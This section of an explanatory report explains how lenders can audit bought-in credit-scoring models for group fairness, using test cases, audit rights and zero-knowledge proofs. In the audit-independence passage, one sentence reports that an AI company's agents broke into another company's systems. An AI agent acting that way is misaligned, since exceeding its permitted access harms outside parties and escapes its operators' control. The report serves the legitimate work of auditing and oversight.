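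If the scorer announces a new version in advance, the lender has time to test it on past applicants before the lender's cut-offs stop working as intended. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that customers update their records on a provider whenever the model version changes. A credit-score contract could also require the scorer to label each score with the model version and offer both the old and new versions for a few months.

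### Submitting test cases

If the scorer accepts test cases, the lender can change one item in a credit record and see how the score changes. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) presents a systematic way to use such tests to find the variables behind a disparity.

They first test whether the disparity could be due to chance. Let $n_{uvk}$ be the number of people in class $k$ and group $v$ who receive decision $u$, and let $m_{uvk}$ be the number expected if decisions were unrelated to group within that class. The test statistic is

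$$F = \sum_k \sum_{u,v} \frac{(n_{uvk}-m_{uvk})^2}{m_{uvk}}$$

To test for equal approval rates, the analyst puts everyone in one class, which makes $F$ the square of the $z$ statistic used earlier. The test for equal opportunity also uses one class, containing only good payers. The test for separation uses two classes, good payers and defaulters. At the usual 5% level, the model fails if $F$ exceeds 3.84 with one class or 5.99 with two.

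Next, the analyst sets one feature to the same value for every applicant, leaves the others unchanged, rescores everyone and recalculates $F$. Repeating this for each possible value produces a "fairness partial dependence plot". If any value brings $F$ below the threshold, the feature is a "candidate variable", meaning it may contribute to the disparity.

Suppose a bank approves 62% of 1,000 applicants in group a and 55% of 1,000 in group b, which gives an $F$ of 10.1. The bank then resubmits all 2,000 records with the age of the oldest account set to ten years. The approval rates become 61% and 58%, and $F$ falls to 1.9, so account age is a candidate variable.

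Hurlin and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 German loans, 310 of them to women. One decision tree approved men and women at significantly different rates even though it didn't use sex. Six of its 14 features were candidate variables, including credit history, savings and whether the applicant had a telephone. Setting the telephone feature to "none" for everyone made the difference in approval rates statistically insignificant and lowered AUC only from 0.8393 to 0.8325. The telephone feature was only weakly related to sex and to default, so a simple check of correlations could easily have missed it.

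Removing a feature and retraining the tree worked less well. Removing credit history, for example, left the difference significant, and removing account status cut AUC to 0.67. This is more evidence against the drop-one analysis that many lenders rely on.

The researchers tested the German models on the same loans they had used to train them. They repeated the exercise on Taiwanese credit card data, with a separate test set of 8,575 people. Setting one feature, the previous payment, to a fixed value made an XGBoost model pass the test and reduced its AUC from 0.7701 to 0.7674.

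However, a model can pass the test and still have a gap. In the invented example, a gap of 3 points remains, and with ten times as many applicants, $F$ would be 18.7 and the model would fail. Trying many features and values makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. A useless model can also pass, as the German tree did when it approved everyone with one value of account status. The plots don't show whether a feature should count. Credit history was a candidate variable, but it was also one of the best predictors of repayment.

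A lender can use this method to identify a feature, but only the scorer can set that feature to a fixed value in the live model. The scorer could do this without retraining the model or knowing which group anyone belongs to.

The scorer may still refuse to accept test cases. Testing 20 features at ten values each for 2,000 applicants takes 400,000 scores. If the model simply adds up points, anyone who changes one feature at a time can work out the points for each feature and copy the model. As a compromise, the scorer could run the tests itself and return only the approval rates and $F$.

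The lender would then have to trust the scorer's answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and tested how well a neural network could estimate each one's gap in average predictions between two groups. Using 100 queries instead of 4 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points if the auditing network was large enough. Seeing the classifiers' internal calculations reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

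Internal access mattered more in a second test, where the auditor had to detect whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different input. The auditor could only guess from yes-or-no answers alone, but did better with the raw score and better still with internal calculations. These classifiers had only five inputs, so the figures won't carry over to a credit score. But the lender can make a basic check for replaced answers by including unaltered records of recent applicants among its test cases and comparing the results with the scores it originally received.

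### Independent audits and supervisors

An independent auditor could see the training data, the definition of default and the model, and report only its conclusions to the lender. The auditor could also repeat the Federal Reserve's proxy test on the commercial model if it had data on group membership. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) suggests non-disclosure clauses to protect company secrets, but warns that outside auditors may lack the technical knowledge to examine a system thoroughly.

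The auditor's independence may also be in doubt. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) discusses audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes the audited company responsible for its auditor's independence and competence. A company can also limit what the auditor may examine. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation at OpenAI after its AI agents broke into another company's systems. Three researchers had six days to answer seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

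A supervisor with legal powers over scorers could require them to provide what a lender can only request. It could also compare several scorers and link their scores to demographic data, as the Federal Reserve did for two commercial scores in 2007. Lenders would benefit from such an inspection only if the supervisor published its findings or required the scorer to make changes.

### Proving a property without revealing the model

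A scorer could use cryptography to prove facts about its model while keeping the model secret. The scorer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model. The code doesn't reveal the model, but the scorer can't later substitute a different model without detection. The scorer then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a particular calculation on the committed model gave a particular result and reveals nothing else.

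Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, use these tools to check a model both before and during use. The provider first commits to its model and a test data set, and proves that approval rates differ by no more than a limit $\theta$:

$$\left|\frac{c_a}{N_a}-\frac{c_b}{N_b}\right| \le \theta$$

where $c_g$ is the number of approvals in group $g$ and $N_g$ is the number of people.

Once the model is in use, the customer sends the auditor a coded fingerprint of each query and its answer. For a credit score, the customer would be the lender. The provider later proves that the gap in these live decisions is also within the limit. The auditor then picks $\nu$ decisions at random from each group, and the provider proves that they match the fingerprints and came from the committed model. If the provider has cheated enough to change the measured gap by $\epsilon$, the chance of catching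 it is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}$$

With 3,800 decisions from each group, a provider that hid one percentage point of the gap would have about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection.

Franzese and colleagues timed the system on a laptop, using a logistic regression and a standard credit-default data set. The initial proof took 154 seconds, each live query took 0.23 seconds, and the later audit took about 83 minutes. They report that the earlier system in *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which proves fairness for individuals rather than groups, needed about four minutes per query for a tiny neural network.

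Newer systems can handle much larger models or data sets. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) produced a fairness proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Uddin and colleagues covered 32,768 US mortgage applications with 32 proofs that took under four seconds each, and the proven gap in approval rates was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap. Their software could not handle boosted trees such as XGBoost.

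For a bought-in score, the bigger problem is deciding what to prove. OATH's initial proof covers a model with a separate cut-off for each group, but US lenders generally can't set separate cut-offs by race or sex. The scorer also doesn't set the lender's cut-off, so a proof for a cut-off of 720 would not cover a lender that used 660. Someone must also supply each applicant's group, which lenders often don't know. OATH can check separation instead of equal approval rates, but only with repayment outcomes, which are missing for refused applicants.

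Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a proof may cover only the audit data, so the auditor needs data that the provider couldn't have used to prepare the model. A proof can also certify a misleading figure, such as one distorted by a placeholder code, and it doesn't explain what causes a gap.

The scorer's commitment to a declared model may be more useful to lenders than the fairness proof. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes an audit that checks whether the declared model produced a set of credit risk scores. A lender could use the same technique to detect whether the scorer has changed the model version without announcing it, even without group data or a fairness criterion.

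Secure hardware is a simpler alternative. The scorer runs the audit in a protected part of a computer chip, and the chip certifies that the agreed calculation ran. Uddin and colleagues note that this is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections.

### Are contractual audit rights worth having?

McConvey and colleagues cite several reasons why audit rights often fail. Many institutions can't judge a vendor's claims about fairness or write suitable requirements into a contract. In a concentrated market, a single buyer has little bargaining power. Technical complexity and poor cooperation from the vendor can also make a right to audit useless. They take these points from earlier research rather than testing them, and they are writing about colleges and public agencies.

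A large bank is in a stronger position because it employs people who validate models, and its supervisors expect it to ask vendors for test results. The tests by Goyal and colleagues also suggest that it can measure a gap without seeing the model. A small lender may lack both the staff and the bargaining power, but several could pay for one audit together.

A general right to "audit the model" leaves a lot to argue about later. A lender would do better to ask for things it can easily check, such as yearly results by group, a fixed number of test cases and 90 days' notice of a new version. It should also be able to end the contract without penalty if the scorer doesn't deliver. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* points out that a contract can divide tasks and liability between the parties but can't override the roles the law assigns them.

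### Who can fix which fault

| Fault | Who is best placed to fix it | What the lender can do |
|---|---|---|
| The cut-off or another lending rule excludes good payers | Lender | Change the rule |
| One feature of the score causes much of the gap | Scorer | Identify it with test cases |
| The model leaves out information that would help predict repayment in one group | Scorer | Add its own data or switch scores |
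| Credit records are thin | Lenders that could report payments, and the bureau | Report its loans and use other evidence |
| A credit record contains a mistake | The company that reported it, and the bureau | Correct its own reports |
| A new version of the score undoes a correction | Scorer, by giving notice | Test the new version and reset its cut-offs |
| Nobody knows applicants' race | Lawmakers | Estimate it, with a range |

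It is harder to tell whether the lender or the scorer should fix a difference in calibration. If two groups with the same score repay a bank's car loans at different rates, the scorer may have misjudged one group, or the score may be accurate for debts in general but not for car loans. The bank can find out which by comparing its own calibration curves with the scorer's validation results by group. If the scorer's results show the same difference, the scorer should correct the model. Otherwise, the bank is better placed to fix the problem, for example by adding its own data on applicants' income and cash flow.
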